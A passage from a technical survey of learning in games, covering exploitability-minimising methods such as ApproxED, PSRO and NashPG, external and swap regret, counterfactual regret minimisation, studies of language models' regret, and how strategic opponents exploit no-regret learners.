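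The other remedy is to keep an ensemble of responses for each player, ten in the experiments, and train the policy against whichever is currently best. If only the best response is trained, the others may never improve enough to be useful, which Martin and Sandholm observed in some games. They therefore train all ten and weight them by rank, with the best weighted ten times as heavily as the worst. An ensemble does not need a whole policy as input, but it can cover only as many kinds of weakness as it has members.

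Martin and Sandholm compared both versions of ApproxED with other gradient methods over 64 trials per game. The games included Kuhn poker with two and three players, rock-paper-scissors with three and four actions, and a security game in which a defender tries to stay close to an attacker. ApproxED did best throughout. Both versions converged on three-player matching pennies and Shapley's game, while all the other methods diverged on both. Shapley's game is a two-player general-sum game on which fictitious play is known to cycle.

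These are small games, and the comparison leaves out CFR and other specialised solvers because they do not readily extend to continuous actions. So the poker results do not show that ApproxED is a good way to solve poker. ApproxED also has the same problem as NashConv in games with several equilibria. In the coordination game above, with accurate responses and a starting probability of 0.4, it would move towards the equilibrium with a payoff of 2/3.

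*Generative Adversarial Equilibrium Solvers* (Goktas, Parkes and colleagues, 2023) trains a single solver on many games. One network takes a description of a game and outputs a policy for every player, while a second outputs profitable deviations from those policies. The first is trained to reduce the gains from deviating and the second to increase them, much as generative adversarial networks train an image generator against a detector of fakes. The trained solver can then compute a proposed equilibrium for a new game of the same kind without training from scratch. Its accuracy is an average over such games, so it is not guaranteed for any particular one.

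### Keeping every best response

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) keep old best responses instead of replacing them. PSRO is a deep-learning version of an older algorithm called double oracle. In each round, it plays the policies collected so far against one another and records the average payoffs in a table. It then finds a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player's only decision is which of these policies to use. Finally, it trains a best response to that equilibrium and adds it to the collection.

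If PSRO starts rock-paper-scissors with a player who always picks rock, the first best response is paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is always to pick paper, so the next best response is scissors. With all three available, the equilibrium is an even mix. Exploitability is 1 with one policy, 1 with two and 0 with three. PSRO can therefore seem to make no progress until it finds a missing policy.

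PSRO treats each best response as an ordinary single-agent learning problem and doesn't use the gradient of exploitability or a step size. The mixture becomes harder to exploit because it has to hold up against every policy in the collection. But an opponent outside the collection may still beat it, and a large game has an enormous number of possible policies. Yu and colleagues note that in the worst case PSRO has to go through every deterministic policy.

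The result is also an equilibrium mixture of policies rather than a single policy. The player draws one policy from the mixture at the start of each game and follows it to the end. To get a single policy, Yu and colleagues trained another network to imitate the mixture's actions, which adds a further source of error.

### Doing without the best response

In larger games, best responses take a lot of computing time. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues wrote a fast program that computes exact ones in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, which is tic-tac-toe with the opponent's marks hidden (*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, 2025). It takes 27 seconds on a 24-core processor. Lockhart and colleagues ran 100,000 iterations of exploitability descent in Leduc poker. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, the best responses alone for that many iterations would take 31 days.

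Learned responses take no less computation if every policy update needs a new one. Yu and colleagues train each of their test exploiters for 10,000 updates. Training one for that long before each of the 250,000 policy updates would take 2.5 billion exploiter updates.

Self-play avoids computing a best response, because each player trains against the other's current policy. However, the policies can cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player favours rock, the other moves towards paper, the first then moves towards scissors, and so on, and they may never settle on playing each move equally often. For this reason, many researchers considered ordinary policy-gradient methods unsuitable for games with hidden information.

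Magnetic mirror descent (MMD), a policy-gradient method from 2023, can stop the cycling by penalising the learner for moving away from a reference policy, usually one that picks every action with equal probability. Training then converges, but to a compromise between playing well and staying close to the reference.

NashPG, the method that Yu and colleagues propose, moves the reference. Each player maximises

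expected payoff − α × (average distance of the policy from the reference)

where α sets the strength of the penalty, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. After a fixed number of updates, the current policy becomes the new reference, and training continues.

Suppose a player has two actions, one of which always earns 0.1 more than the other, and α is 0.2, the value Yu and colleagues use in their main experiments. If the reference policy picks each action half the time, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty still picks the worse action 38% of the time. MMD with this penalty would stay at that policy. NashPG makes it the new reference, and each further round multiplies the odds in favour of the better action by about 1.65. After ten rounds, the policy picks the worse action less than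 1% of the time.

In Kuhn poker, Yu and colleagues tried to remove the compromise in a more obvious way, by gradually reducing α to almost zero. Exploitability fell at first, but the training diverged as α became small.

An idealised version of NashPG provably gets strictly closer to equilibrium in every round and converges to one in two-player zero-sum games. NashPG itself has no such guarantee, because it stops each round after a fixed number of updates and measures distance differently. Its advantage is simplicity, since its code differs from ordinary self-play with PPO by only about 20 lines.

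In Leduc poker and two hidden-move board games, where Yu and colleagues could compute exploitability exactly, NashPG did as well as or better than NFSP, PSRO, MMD and R-NaD, an earlier method with a moving reference. In Kuhn poker, NashPG was about level with the other methods. To find out why R-NaD fell behind, Yu and colleagues replaced its update rule with PPO and kept the rest. R-NaD then did worse in the two small poker games but closed much of the gap with NashPG in larger games, which suggests that the quality of the basic learning algorithm matters a great deal.

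The direct matches are harder to interpret. In no-limit hold'em, NashPG won between 10% and 16% of a starting stack per game from the other four methods. If each game was a single hand, the losing policies lost over ten times what they would have lost by always folding. Beating such weak players is little evidence of how exploitable NashPG is.

### A comparison over 7,000 training runs

Most papers on these algorithms measured exact exploitability only in tiny games such as Leduc poker, which has 936 information states. Rudolph and colleagues used five games with between 6 million and 27 million information states. These were Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player, two versions of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, and two versions of Dark Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board without seeing their opponent's pieces. They tested the hypothesis that ordinary policy-gradient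 methods, properly tuned, would match or beat algorithms designed for games.

The experiments covered seven algorithms. For each algorithm in each game, 50 random combinations of settings were run three times each, and the five with the lowest exploitability were then run ten more times each. That made 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 final runs, each 10 million steps long, which together took over 345,000 hours of processor time.

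| Algorithm | Basis | Exploitability relative to the others |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG, MMD | Policy gradients | Lowest, and roughly equal to one another |
| R-NaD | Moving reference policy | Close to the lowest in some games, usually higher |
| NFSP | Fictitious play | Close to the lowest in some games, usually higher |
| PSRO | Double oracle | High, except for occasional success in one game |
| ESCHER | CFR | High in every game |

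In all five games, an exploitability of 1 means a best responder wins every time from either seat. In four of them, the median setting of PSRO scored at least 0.98, and even the setting at the tenth percentile scored between 0.72 and 0.80. Rudolph and colleagues tried training each best response for longer, but the scores got worse, presumably because fewer responses then fitted into the 10 million steps. PSRO succeeded only occasionally, in the standard version of Dark Hex, where some runs found an exact equilibrium. There the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins, so a single good best response can be enough.

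The weight given to the entropy bonus helps explain why earlier papers reported poor results for PPO. Policy-gradient methods usually include this bonus to keep the policy random. The best weights in these games were between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in seven popular software libraries are between 0 and 0.01. PPO would have been much more exploitable with those defaults than with a better weight.

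Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have proved their hypothesis. Four of their five games are similar, and they tested only one algorithm each from the families based on fictitious play, double oracle and CFR, though there are dozens of variants. Preliminary experiments suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving with more steps. They also tuned the algorithms they expected to lose, although they published every run. Their tuning of the policy-gradient methods started from a bonus of 0.05, taken from earlier work in which MMD had already done well in two of the five games, while many of NFSP's settings started from an example written for Leduc poker.

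The experiments did not include exploitability descent or ApproxED, so they don't show how low direct minimisation could get exploitability with the same amount of computing. MMD did leave room for improvement. In one version of Dark Hex, its approximate exploitability was still about 0.20 after 10 million steps, while a variant of CFR with complete access to the game reached 0.001.

Still, computing a best response at every update is probably not the most efficient way to close that gap in large two-player zero-sum games. The policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability in this comparison without using best responses in their updates. The case for direct minimisation is stronger in games like Shapley's, where the less compute-intensive gradient methods diverged, although the equilibrium it finds there may still be poor.

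## Regret against the best fixed action in hindsight

A player can get close to equilibrium without computing a best response to the opponent's current policy. After each round, it only needs to calculate what each of its actions would have earned, then favor the actions that have done well so far. External regret is the usual measure of how well this works.

Suppose the learner plays n rounds and has k actions. Write uₜ(a) for what action a would have earned in round t, given what the co-players did in that round, and aₜ for the action the learner took. Then

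external regret = [max over a of Σₜ uₜ(a)] − Σₜ uₜ(aₜ)

If the learner randomises, its expected payoff takes the place of uₜ(aₜ). Average regret is external regret divided by n.

Calculating this regret means keeping the co-players' actions as they were, even those that were reactions to the learner. The calculation in the first section that gave a gap of 3 against tit-for-tat also kept them fixed. A later section covers comparators to which the co-players react.

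External regret can be negative, unlike a best-response gap, because the comparator is a single action for all n rounds. If an opponent alternates between rock and paper and the learner anticipates this, the learner wins every round and averages a payoff of 1. The best fixed action, paper, would have averaged 0.5, so the average regret is −0.5.

An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average regret shrinks to zero or below as the number of rounds grows, whatever the co-players do. Total regret may still grow, but more slowly than the number of rounds.

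### Why the learner has to randomise

An obvious algorithm, follow the leader, plays whichever action would have earned the most so far. Suppose there are two actions, A and B. In the first round, A gives a reward of 0.5 and B gives 0. After that, B gives 1 and A gives 0 in even rounds, and the reverse in odd rounds. The leading action always gives 0 in the next round, so the learner earns nothing from the second round on. Playing either action in every round would have earned an average of about 0.5 per round.

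*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that every deterministic algorithm has this problem. An opponent who knows the algorithm can predict its next action and give that action a reward of 0 and every other action a reward of 1. The learner then gets a total reward of 0. With two actions, the learner must have played one of them in at most half the rounds, and always playing that action would have given a reward of 1 in each of the other rounds. The average regret is therefore at least 1/2, however long the game lasts.

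A learner that randomises avoids this because the opponent may know the probabilities but can't know which action the learner will choose. If one action has a payoff of 0 and the other has a payoff of 1, a learner that chooses by tossing a fair coin gets 0.5 on average, whichever action the opponent gives the higher payoff.

### Exponential weights

Exponential weights is a softer version of follow the leader. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and h, and U(a) is the total that action a would have earned so far. The learner picks each action with

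probability of a, proportional to (1 + ε)^(U(a)/h)

where ε is the learning rate. With ε = 1 and h = 1, every point doubles an action's weight. If three actions would have earned 0, 2 and 1 so far, their weights are 1, 4 and 2, and the learner plays them with probabilities 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7.

Hartline gives the guarantee that the learner's expected total is at least (1 − ε) times the best fixed action's total, minus (h/ε) ln k. The first loss comes from reacting to noise and grows with ε. The second comes from learning slowly and shrinks with ε. The best fixed action earns at most hn, so the two losses balance at ε = √((ln k)/n), which gives

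average regret ≤ 2h √((ln k)/n)

With 3 actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds, ε is about 0.01 and the bound is about 0.021. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. The bound grows slowly with the number of actions, and going from 3 to 1,000 actions over the same 10,000 rounds raises it only to 0.053.

This assumes that the learner sees the payoff of every action. In a bandit problem, it sees only the payoff of the action it took. It can still run exponential weights on estimated payoffs, dividing each observed payoff by the probability of having picked that action and recording zero for the others. If an action has a payoff of 0.5 and is picked a tenth of the time, its estimate is 5 in a tenth of rounds and 0 in the rest, which averages to the true payoff of 0.5. The learner also has to try every action occasionally. The best bound that Hartline cites for this method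 is 2.63h √((k ln k)/n), or about 0.048 in the example above.

### Regret matching

Regret matching needs no learning rate. For each action, the learner keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the learner's policy did. It then plays each action with a probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, it plays all actions with equal probability.

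| Round | Learner's policy (rock, paper, scissors) | Opponent plays | Regrets this round | Cumulative regrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Paper | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | Rock | 1, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 | | | |

In the second round the learner plays scissors and loses to rock. Rock would have drawn, which is 1 better, and paper would have won, which is 2 better. The cumulative regrets are now 0, 2 and 1, so the probabilities for the third round are 0, 2/3 and 1/3. Exponential weights with ε = 1 and h = 1 would still play rock a seventh of the time. The average regret of regret matching also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

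### Counterfactual regret minimisation

In a sequential game such as poker, a "fixed action" is a plan that specifies what to do in every situation. A player with two actions at each of 400 decision points has 2⁴⁰⁰ plans, or about 10¹²⁰, far too many to keep a total for each.

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, runs a separate copy of regret matching at each decision point. The payoff it uses for each action is called the counterfactual value. This is the expected payoff after taking the action, summed over the situations the player could be in, with each situation weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring it about if the player did everything possible to get there.

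In Kuhn poker, each player antes one chip, receives one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and may bet one more chip. Suppose the first player holds the queen and checks, and the opponent bets always with the king and half the time with the jack. There are six equally likely deals, so the weight is 1/6 for facing a king and 1/12 for facing a jack. Folding loses one chip either way, so its counterfactual value is −1/4. Calling loses two chips to the king and wins two from the jack, so its value is −1/3 + 1/6 = −1/6. If the current policy calls half the time, its value is −5/24, and the regret is +1/24 for calling and −1/24 for folding.

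These weights exclude the probability that the first player checks. If they included it, a player who almost never checked with a queen would learn almost nothing about what to do after checking, and so couldn't tell whether checking was a good idea.

CFR works because a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum, over all decision points, of the largest cumulative regret at each one, again counting negative totals as zero. Keeping regret low at each decision point separately therefore keeps the player's overall regret low against all 10¹²⁰ plans.

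### From average regret to exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, external regret is directly related to NashConv. Let xₜ and yₜ be the two players' policies in round t, and let x̄ and ȳ be their averages over all rounds. Let u be the first player's payoff and ū its average over the rounds as played.

A fixed policy x′ would have earned an average of u(x′, ȳ), because playing against each of the opponent's past policies in turn gives the same average as playing against their mixture. So

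first player's average regret = [max over x′ of u(x′, ȳ)] − ū

second player's average regret = [max over y′ of −u(x̄, y′)] + ū

When we add the two average regrets, ū cancels, leaving the payoff of a best response to ȳ plus the payoff of a best response to x̄. In a zero-sum game, this sum is exactly the NashConv of the average policies.

If both players use exponential weights in rock-paper-scissors, where payoffs span a range of 2, each has an average regret of at most 0.042 after 10,000 rounds. The NashConv of their average policies is then at most 0.084, and their exploitability at most 0.042. However, we can infer little about exploitability from one player's low regret if the other player's regret is high.

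The identity applies to the average policies, and the last policies can be much worse. Hartline describes two players who take turns best-responding to each other in a variant of rock-paper-scissors. In the ordinary game, the same process cycles through rock against scissors, rock against paper, scissors against paper, scissors against rock, paper against rock and paper against scissors. Over these six rounds each player wins three times and loses three times, and any fixed action would also have averaged zero, so both regrets are zero. Both average policies play each action a third of the time, which nobody can exploit. But in every round each player's policy is a single action, with an exploitability of 1.

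So the average policy is the one to deploy. In a sequential game, a player can do this by drawing one of the past policies at random before each game, as with PSRO's mixture. Averaging the action probabilities at each decision point gives the same behaviour only if each past policy is weighted by its own probability of reaching that point.

### What survives in general-sum games

In general-sum games ū no longer cancels, and low regret no longer implies low NashConv. Take the coordination game from the earlier sections, which gives both players 2 if both go left, 1 if both go right and nothing otherwise. Suppose they go left together in odd rounds and right together in even rounds, for an average of 1.5 each. The best fixed action, always going left, would have given each player an average of 1, so each has an average regret of −0.5. But each player's average policy is to go left half the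 time, and if they played those policies independently they would get 0.75 each. Either could raise that to 1 by always going left, so the NashConv is 0.5.

The averages lose the coordination between the players. A weaker result holds for their joint play, meaning how often each combination of actions occurred. Suppose a mediator picks a past round at random and tells each player to repeat their action from that round. The joint distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player could gain by committing in advance to one fixed action instead. This is equivalent to no player having positive external regret. So if every player uses a no-regret algorithm, their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, although it may keep moving within the set.

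Hartline presents this as a realistic alternative to Nash equilibrium. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium in reasonable time in every two-player general-sum game, so we can't expect simple learning rules to do so either.

No-regret learning gives the individual learner a modest guarantee that its average payoff will eventually be at least what it could have secured on its own, which is 2/3 in the coordination game. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always the best action, so a no-regret learner must stop cooperating almost entirely. Two such learners end up with about 1 point each per round, instead of the 4 they would each get by cooperating.

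### Swap regret

Some coarse correlated equilibria involve plainly bad play. In Hartline's variant of rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores −6 for both players. Suppose that in every round one player plays scissors and the other plays paper, with the roles assigned at random. Each player averages 0. Always playing rock would also average 0, and always playing paper or scissors would average less because of ties, so neither player has any external regret. Yet whoever plays paper always loses, and a player who switched to rock each time they would have played paper would win every round.

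Swap regret measures improvements of this kind. It is the most a player could have gained by applying a rule f that replaces every use of each action a with f(a). In this example, it is 1 per round. The rule can replace every action with the same one, so swap regret is never smaller than external regret. When every player's average swap regret goes to zero, joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, in which no player can gain by deviating even after hearing the mediator's recommendation.

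Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2007 how to turn any algorithm with low external regret into one with low swap regret. The learner runs one copy of the algorithm for each action, and each copy handles the rounds in which the learner plays its action. Each copy outputs a probability for every action. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and copy A outputs 0.9 and 0.1 while copy B outputs 0.3 and 0.7. The learner then plays A with probability 0.75, because choosing copy A with probability 0.75 and drawing an action from the chosen copy's probabilities also gives A with probability 0.75. After each round, the learner updates each copy using the payoffs multiplied by the probability with which it played that copy's action.

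Combined with exponential weights, this gives an average swap regret of at most 2h √((k ln k)/n) in the better version of the bound. In the earlier example, that bound is 0.036, compared with 0.021 for external regret. The difference between the two kinds of regret also determines how far a strategic opponent can manipulate the learner (see the next section).

### Language models and regret

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the external regret of language models, mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*. In each round, the model received the past losses of all its actions and gave the probabilities with which it would choose its next action. The prompts did not include an instruction to minimise regret. The baselines were two classical no-regret algorithms: follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL), a family that includes exponential weights, and follow-the-perturbed-leader,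 which adds random noise to each action's record.

In most tests the models' regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds. This held for random and trending losses, for six standard two-player games, and for 100 randomly generated games with three or four players. The classical algorithms did better in the longest runs. Over 500 rounds of random losses, GPT-4o's regret grew roughly as the number of rounds to the power 0.85, compared with 0.6 for FTRL. GPT-4o saw only a summary of past losses in these runs.

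GPT-4 did poorly on two simple loss sequences. In one, the action to which it gave the higher probability had a loss of 10 and the other had a loss of 0, much like the opponent that defeats deterministic algorithms. In the other, the better action alternated and the losses were somewhat noisy. Over 20 repetitions of each, Park and colleagues could not rule out that regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. Without the noise, GPT-4 handled the alternation easily because it identified the pattern. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their failures are little evidence about current models.

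To correct them, the paper proposes training on regret directly:

regret-loss = average over training sequences of H(regret on the sequence)

where H is a convex function, such as the square. The model outputs a policy for every round, and training adjusts its parameters to lower the result. No one has to label the correct actions. Small transformers trained this way, which read and wrote numbers rather than text, kept their regret growing slowly on both of the sequences that defeated GPT-4.

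The choice of H matters because training on plain regret is equivalent to minimising the model's average loss, as the first section shows. In *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, Park and Ozdaglar (2026) draw the losses independently with a mean of zero, so every policy has the same expected loss and training on plain regret would not favour any of them. They square the regret, which puts most weight on the sequences where it is largest.

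They prove that for a one-layer attention model, exponential weights with a suitable learning rate is a stationary point of this loss, where the gradient is zero. This doesn't guarantee that training reaches that point, so they also trained such models from random starting points, with 3 actions and 20 rounds. The resulting policies differed from exponential weights by only 2.7% of the probability on average. When two of these models played a weighted version of rock-paper-scissors for 20 rounds, the most either could have gained by playing one fixed action throughout was 0.083 a round, compared with 0.111 if both had chosen each action with equal probability.

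Park and Ozdaglar also introduce a swap-regret loss for a model whose structure copies Blum and Mansour's construction. In the same game, the largest gain from replacing one action with another was 0.063, close to the classical algorithm's 0.062. That result relied on rescaling the learned step size by a factor chosen in advance. Without the rescaling, the largest gain was 0.097.

Regret-loss is harder to apply to models that produce text, because gradients do not pass easily back through sampled words. In *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, Park, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore have the model attempt a decision task several times with written reasoning, fine-tune it on the attempts with the lowest regret, and repeat the process. The tasks put online learning and bandit problems into everyday settings such as healthcare and marketing. The paper reports lower regret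 and better exploration for three small open models and GPT-4o mini, including on tasks with different numbers of rounds and actions.

In their bandit problems, regret compares the average reward of the best action with the average rewards of the actions the model chose. This removes the luck in individual rewards, but the trainer has to know the true averages. If the trainer instead uses the realised rewards, and all the attempts face the same sequence of rewards, ranking the attempts by regret gives the same order as ranking them by total reward, so it is unclear how much of the improvement requires regret. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* that reinforcement learning on rewards also increased exploration in bandit problems.

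### Regret matching between cooperating models

*TRACER* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses regret matching to decide which of two cooperating models should act. One model proposes an answer to a question and the other reviews it. Each model has a controller that chooses whether the model speaks or skips its turn, for up to five turns. The controllers' only inputs are the turn number and a running score of the reviewer's verdicts on the current answer.

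Regret is the value of speaking or skipping minus the expected value of the controller's current policy. For the proposer's controller, skipping is worth 1 if the current answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, and speaking is scored the same way on the new answer. Suppose the current answer is wrong, the new one is right and the controller speaks half the time. The regret is then +1 for speaking and −1 for skipping. These regrets accumulate over the training questions, separately for each combination of turn and score. Reinforcement learning trains the models themselves, with rewards for correct answers and correct reviews.

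Li and colleagues trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested on GSM8K; MATH500, which is harder; and GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. The table gives the average accuracy over the three test sets, in per cent.

| Method | Phi-3 Mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One model, prompted to reason step by step | 52.2 | 67.8 |
| Majority vote over ten such answers | 52.3 | 62.4 |
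| TRACER | 50.3 | 61.9 |
| Debate between models, untrained | 51.1 | 56.1 |
| MAPoRL (several models trained together) | 48.9 | 38.2 |
| One model trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method | 46.6 | 46.5 |

TRACER beat every method that used reinforcement learning but did worse than prompting a single model. Its lead over the trained single models comes largely from GPQA-Diamond, where the GRPO models scored 9% and 3%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so these models probably often failed to give an answer in a readable form. On GSM8K, TRACER was less than one percentage point ahead of the best trained single model.

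With all learning switched off, TRACER's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.5 points with Phi-3 but only 0.5 points with Qwen, which is 7 of the 1,319 test questions. Replacing just the proposer's controller with random choices lowered accuracy more, by 9.7 points with Phi-3 and 5.5 with Qwen. Removing one learned part did more harm than removing all of them, which is odd and makes it hard to say how much regret matching contributes.

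Li and colleagues also claim convergence guarantees based on CFR. But CFR is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and the two controllers' payoffs do not sum to zero. Each controller's regret also depends on whether a single turn was right rather than on the team's final answer, so even with zero regret, the models might not work together as well as they could.

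## How a strategic opponent exploits a regret minimiser

A no-regret learner earns about as much on average as the best fixed action would have earned against the moves the opponent made. This guarantee puts no limit on what the opponent earns. It also treats the opponent's moves as fixed, even if the opponent chose them to influence what the learner learns. An opponent can therefore profit from a learner with zero regret by exploiting the rule that updates the learner's policy, rather than exploiting one fixed policy.

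### What an opponent gains by committing

In an example game, the opponent chooses Up or Down and the learner chooses Left or Right. Each cell lists the opponent's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Up always earns the opponent 1 more than Down. In a single simultaneous round, the opponent therefore plays Up, the learner responds with Left, and the opponent gets 2 while the learner gets 1. But if the opponent could commit to Down beforehand, the learner would choose Right and the opponent would get 3. The opponent can do even better by committing to choose between Up and Down with a fair coin. The learner is then indifferent between Left and Right, and if it chooses Right, the opponent averages 3.5.

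This payoff of 3.5 is the opponent's Stackelberg value. A player's Stackelberg value is the highest payoff they can get by committing to a policy first, when the other player best-responds and breaks ties in the first player's favour.

In a repeated game, the opponent can play the same policy every round, without announcing it, and wait for the learner to find the best response. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that this gets the opponent arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret algorithm. They assume that none of the learner's actions is always matched or beaten by some mix of its other actions. Without this assumption, the opponent might be unable to make the action it wants the learner to choose strictly better for the learner than the alternatives.

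The learner needs a strict reason to play Right because it may break ties either way. Suppose the opponent plays Up 40% of the time. Right then earns the learner 0.6 and Left earns it 0.4, so each play of Left adds 0.2 to its regret. Over 10,000 rounds, exponential weights has a total regret of at most about 167, so it plays Left at most about 830 times, and the opponent averages at least 3.23. If the opponent had played Up 49% of the time, each play of Left would have added only 0.02 to the learner's regret, and the learner could have played Left more than 8,000 times within the same bound.

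The learner ends up with about 0.6 per round, compared with 1 in the equilibrium of the one-round game. Its regret still vanishes because no fixed action would have done better against an opponent who plays Up 40% of the time.

In a zero-sum game, the Stackelberg value equals the value of the game, so committing first brings no advantage. The opponent can exceed this value only by as much as the learner's regret. In a short game, this gain is worth pursuing. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) shows that an opponent who knows the update rule of a follow-the-regularised-leader algorithm, such as exponential weights, can push the algorithm's regret to within a constant factor of the theoretical limit. With a well-chosen learning rate, the opponent's extra gain per round still goes to zero.

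### Getting more than the Stackelberg value

Outside zero-sum games, an opponent that changes its policy at the right moment can sometimes do much better than one that commits to a fixed strategy. Deng and colleagues show this for mean-based learners, which rarely play an action whose total payoff so far is well below the best action's. Over n rounds, whenever an action's total is more than γn below the best, the learner plays it with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks to zero as n grows. Exponential weights and follow-the-perturbed-leader are mean-based.

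In their example, the learner has three actions. The version below follows Hartline in making the learner's small payoff for Top and Left a constant, here 0.1. The opponent's payoff is again listed first.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent does best when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if the opponent plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, which gives the opponent −2. If the opponent plays Bottom half the time or less, it gets at most 0 on average when the learner plays Right, and always gets 0 when the learner plays Left. The opponent's Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

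Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the opponent plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the learner always play the action with the highest total so far.

| Rounds | Opponent | Learner | Opponent earns | Learner earns | Final totals for Left, Mid, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 | 0, −450, 0 |
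| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 | −450, 0, 0 |

The first phase earns the opponent nothing, but it leaves Mid with a total payoff of −500. When the opponent switches to Bottom, Mid immediately becomes the best response, but it needs 500 rounds to make up the loss. Left's lead of 50 over Right disappears much sooner, and the learner plays Right for the remaining 450 rounds, as the opponent wants. The opponent averages 0.9 a round, whereas committing would have earned it 0.

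The learner's total is 50 − 50 + 0 = 0. Always playing Left would have earned −450, and always playing Mid or Right would have earned 0, so the learner has no regret. A real mean-based learner switches gradually between two actions when the actions' totals are close. This lowers both players' payoffs somewhat, but the share of the game spent switching shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer.

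The opponent has to know roughly how long the game will last. Mid's total payoff catches up with Right's in round 1,000, so if the opponent kept playing Bottom, the learner would switch to Mid and the opponent would lose 2 a round. Going back to Top wouldn't help much, because the learner would keep playing Right for thousands of rounds before Left's total caught up, and the opponent would again lose 2 a round.

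*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) also shows that, against any no-regret learner, the opponent can earn at most its best payoff among all patterns of joint play that leave the learner without external regret. A linear program finds this maximum. In the game above it is about 1.05 a round, so the two-phase plan gets most of it. In every game, the opponent can reach the maximum against some specially built no-regret algorithm, but in some games it cannot do so against any mean-based learner.

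Finding the best plan against a mean-based learner is harder. Deng and colleagues treat the learner's totals as a position in a space divided into regions, one for each action the learner might play. The opponent's moves shift this position, and finding the best route is left as an open problem. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) notes that the route may pass through positions that a committed opponent would never reach. In the example, an opponent that played Top and Bottom equally often would lower Left's total by 0.45 a round, so Left would never build the lead that the plan depends on.

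Hartline describes a similar result for a seller who repeatedly sells to a buyer who uses a mean-based algorithm. The seller can extract the buyer's full surplus, which is more than the monopoly revenue it would get by committing to one price.

### Swap regret as a defence

In each of the last 450 rounds, the learner played Right and the opponent played Bottom. Mid would have earned the learner 1 each time, so its swap regret is 450, even though its external regret is zero.

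Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent cannot do better than its Stackelberg value against a learner with vanishing swap regret. Their proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played Right, the opponent played some mix of its actions. If another action would have earned the learner noticeably more against that mix, the learner would have noticeable swap regret, so Right must be nearly a best response. The opponent's average payoff in those rounds is therefore close to something it could have had by committing to the same mix, which means it is at most about the Stackelberg value. The same holds for the rounds with Left and with Mid, and so for the whole game.

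In Blum and Mansour's construction from the previous section, the learner keeps a separate record for each action. When it switches to Right in the example, the record for Right is nearly empty, so the 500 points that Mid lost earlier carry little weight. After a few rounds of Bottom, the record shows that Mid is better, and the opponent starts losing 2 a round.

Keeping separate records slows learning down. With k actions, the simplest version of the construction has a regret bound k times as large as that of exponential weights, so it needs k² times as many rounds for the same guarantee. The better version needs k times as many. With 100 actions, the simplest version needs 10,000 times as many rounds and the better version needs 100 times as many.

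An opponent may also profit greatly from a learner with low swap regret if the learner has little at stake. Hartline gives a game in which the opponent earns 1 when it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner earns a small amount ε when the opponent plays Up and the learner plays Right, and 0 otherwise. The Stackelberg value is 0, because the learner prefers Right if the opponent ever plays Up. Suppose, however, that ε is 0.01, the opponent always plays Up, and the learner still plays Left half the time. The learner's average swap regret is only 0.005, but the opponent earns 0.5 per round. A learner that knew its payoffs never exceeded 0.01 could rescale them and learn faster, but this would not help if other actions in the game had payoffs near 1.

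Low swap regret still lets the opponent get the Stackelberg value. In the first game of this section, a committed opponent leaves the learner with about 0.6 instead of 1. Brown and colleagues show that when two no-swap-regret learners play almost any game without a pure Nash equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises), at least one of them could earn significantly more by switching to its Stackelberg policy. They also find games in which an opponent that doesn't know the payoffs can learn its Stackelberg policy quickly against any no-swap-regret learner, but needs exponentially many rounds against a mean-based one.

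A learner with only two actions is protected if its external regret vanishes, because its swap regret then vanishes too. Replacing every Left with Right is the same as always playing Right, and replacing every Right with Left is the same as always playing Left. The gain from exchanging the two actions is the sum of the gains from these replacements. The manipulation therefore needs a learner with at least three actions.

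### Several learners at once

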